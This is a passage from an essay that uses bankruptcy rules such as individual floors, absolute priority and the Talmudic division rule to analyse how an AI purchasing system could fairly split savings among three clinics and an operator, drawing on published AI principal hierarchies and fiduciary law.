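A fixed baseline can become impossible to meet. If published prices fell by a fifth, the clinics' separate purchases would cost $160,000 under the formula, while a long-term joint contract might still cost $170,000. No split of the bill could then satisfy all three floors. A company whose plan cannot meet its creditors' floors may end up in Chapter 7. The clinics' contract would need a similar fallback, such as a right to leave without penalty or an obligation on the operator to cover the difference.

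The principals can make threats too. Eidenmüller and Mayer observe that parties to a restructuring may go to some expense to discover or manipulate each other's best alternative to a deal. North buys half of the supplies, so it could threaten to leave, and the others would then lose most of the bulk discount. Fixing the baseline would stop this threat from changing anyone's floor, but North could still use it to demand more of the $30,000 saving.

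### Authority is not a claim

Absolute priority divides the surplus by rank, and AI developers publish rankings. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, includes a "chain of command". According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, each instruction has a level of authority, and the model should follow the one with higher authority when two conflict. Similarly, the chapter *Understanding Principals* in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) names Anthropic, operators (businesses that build on Claude) and users as the three main types of principal, with Anthropic at the top.

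One could treat the developer as the senior creditor, the operator as the junior creditor and the user as the shareholder. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, gives this analogy some support, since he reads the constitution as generally putting Anthropic's own interests ahead of those of operators and users.

But a creditor's priority is limited to the amount it is owed. The invented company's bank stops collecting once it has its $50m, and the rest goes to those below it. The operator's authority isn't tied to a debt, so if higher rank gave the operator a prior claim on the clinics' savings, it would take the whole $30,000 every month. The operator may well be entitled to restrict the system to approved suppliers, even when a clinic asks for a different one, but that doesn't mean it owns the money the clinics save. Agency law suggests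 the opposite, since *AI Agents and the Law* describes a duty to pass all the benefits of an agent's work to its principal.

These rankings also do not settle the dispute among the clinics, because all three are users with the same authority. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which offers a checklist for systems that must act in people's interests, separates the question of whether some categories of principal have priority from the question of how the system combines several principals' interests. Trust law may be a better model than bankruptcy for the second question. Kolt points out that a trustee can have a duty to treat several beneficiaries impartially, but that duty does not determine what an impartial split of $30,000 would be.

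Casey would object that bankruptcy does not rest on fixed entitlements either. In his view, it works almost entirely by interfering with the rights people have outside bankruptcy, and those rights deserve no special respect. This is a serious objection to the theory that bankruptcy should copy state law, but it matters less here because a judge still needs a ranking from a state legislature or Congress before applying absolute priority. The clinics have no such ranking and would have to agree on one before they could apply the rule.

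### What has to share a unit

Bankruptcy converts everything into dollars, however crudely, but much of what AI systems allocate has no obvious price. Kolt asks how to measure a user's interests when they are inconsistent or change over time. LaCroix argues that alignment involves trade-offs among competing values that no single technical measure can settle.

A floor based on individual rationality doesn't need a common unit, because it compares each party only with its own baseline. North's result could be measured in dollars and South's in days of delay, without anyone deciding how many of South's days are worth one of North's dollars. The system would need a common unit only to share the gains equally or maximise their total.

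It is harder to weigh different kinds of gains and losses for a single principal. Suppose the joint order saves South $6,000 but delivers its vaccines four days later. A floor based on money alone would allow this, but one that required South to be no worse off in any respect would forbid it, even if South would happily wait four days for $6,000. If the system asked South to put a price on the delay, South would have a reason to exaggerate.

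A partial solution, as in bankruptcy, is to let people waive the floor. South could accept the delay without giving a reason, but the stricter floor would apply if it did not reply. This default would be especially useful for a system with many users, since Kolt considers it highly impractical, if not impossible, to get informed consent from thousands or millions of people.

### What is worth borrowing

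The rule's most useful feature is that each principal has its own floor. The table shows three ways to split the clinics' joint bill, excluding the operator's fee.

| Clinic | Buying alone | Floor for the group only | Equal savings | Savings in proportion to spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | $100,000 | $78,000 | $90,000 | $85,000 |
| East | $60,000 | $47,000 | $50,000 | $51,000 |
| South | $40,000 | $45,000 | $30,000 | $34,000 |
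| Total | $200,000 | $170,000 | $170,000 | $170,000 |

In the third column, the clinics save $30,000 as a group, and North and East would both vote for the split, but South pays $5,000 more than it would alone. Individual floors rule out this split, but they do not help to choose between the last two columns, so the clinics need a separate rule for the surplus, preferably one they adopt before they know who will gain from it. Similarly, the system in the wealth-management paper first excludes any portfolio that breaks the rules on suitability, conflicts of interest and third-party payments, and only then weighs the client's interests against the firm's.

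That paper also comes closest to proposing a written counterfactual that someone could contest. The firm would record how much weight its own commercial interests receive, which alternatives it considered, and a reference service for comparison. A reviewer could then examine each concession the client makes to the firm. For the clinics, the equivalent would be a short document stating where the baseline prices come from, when they start to apply, who may challenge them, and what happens if the system cannot meet the floors.

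The burden of proof should stay with whoever proposes the division, as it does in Chapter 11. The operator has the system's records, and software can produce them automatically, so the operator can usually prove its case more cheaply than a clinic could disprove it. But the principals will have to prove some facts themselves, and the cost of doing so affects whether they tell the truth.

*Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) gives conditions under which claimants in O'Neill's bankruptcy problem report their claims truthfully. It assumes that a claimant pays a certain amount to support each unit of a true claim and at least as much for each unit of a false one. Everyone tells the truth if supporting a true unit never costs more than the smallest gain from claiming it, and supporting a false unit never costs less than the largest gain.

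Suppose two clinics need 80 and 60 boxes of gloves, but only 100 are available. The two-person version of the Talmudic rule gives them 60 and 40. If the second clinic pretends to need 80, each gets 50, so claiming 20 boxes it doesn't need brings it 10 more. Each additional box claimed, up to 100, brings half a box. An honest claim is therefore worth making if proving it costs no more than half a box's value per box claimed, and a false claim brings no net gain if supporting it costs at least that much.

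| Division rule | Most that proof of a true unit may cost | Least that a false unit must cost |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0 | 1 |
| Talmudic, two claimants | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Adjusted Talmudic, three claimants | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Under proportional division, claiming one more unit can bring a creditor anything from almost nothing to almost a full unit, depending on the other claims. Any cost of proof therefore discourages some honest claimants, and only a penalty worth a full unit deters every lie. Zumer and colleagues conclude that a court cannot sensibly choose its rules of evidence without considering how it will divide the money. An AI system that could read invoices at almost no cost would make proportional division more practical, if someone also penalised false claims heavily enough.

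The Chapter 7 amount does not carry over, and neither does absolute priority unless the principals have already agreed on a ranking with amounts attached. The timing also fits badly, because a judge applies the test once, while the clinics' system splits a bill every month. Suppose South would pay $40,000 a month alone, or $480,000 a year. Under the shared system it might pay $42,000 in January and $33,000 in each of the other eleven months, for a total of $405,000. A monthly floor would rule out the January bill. A yearly floor would allow it, but would leave South $2,000 worse off if the arrangement ended on 31 January. The contract could combine a yearly floor with a refund, when a clinic leaves, of anything it has paid beyond what it would have paid alone, as long as the operator has set aside the money.
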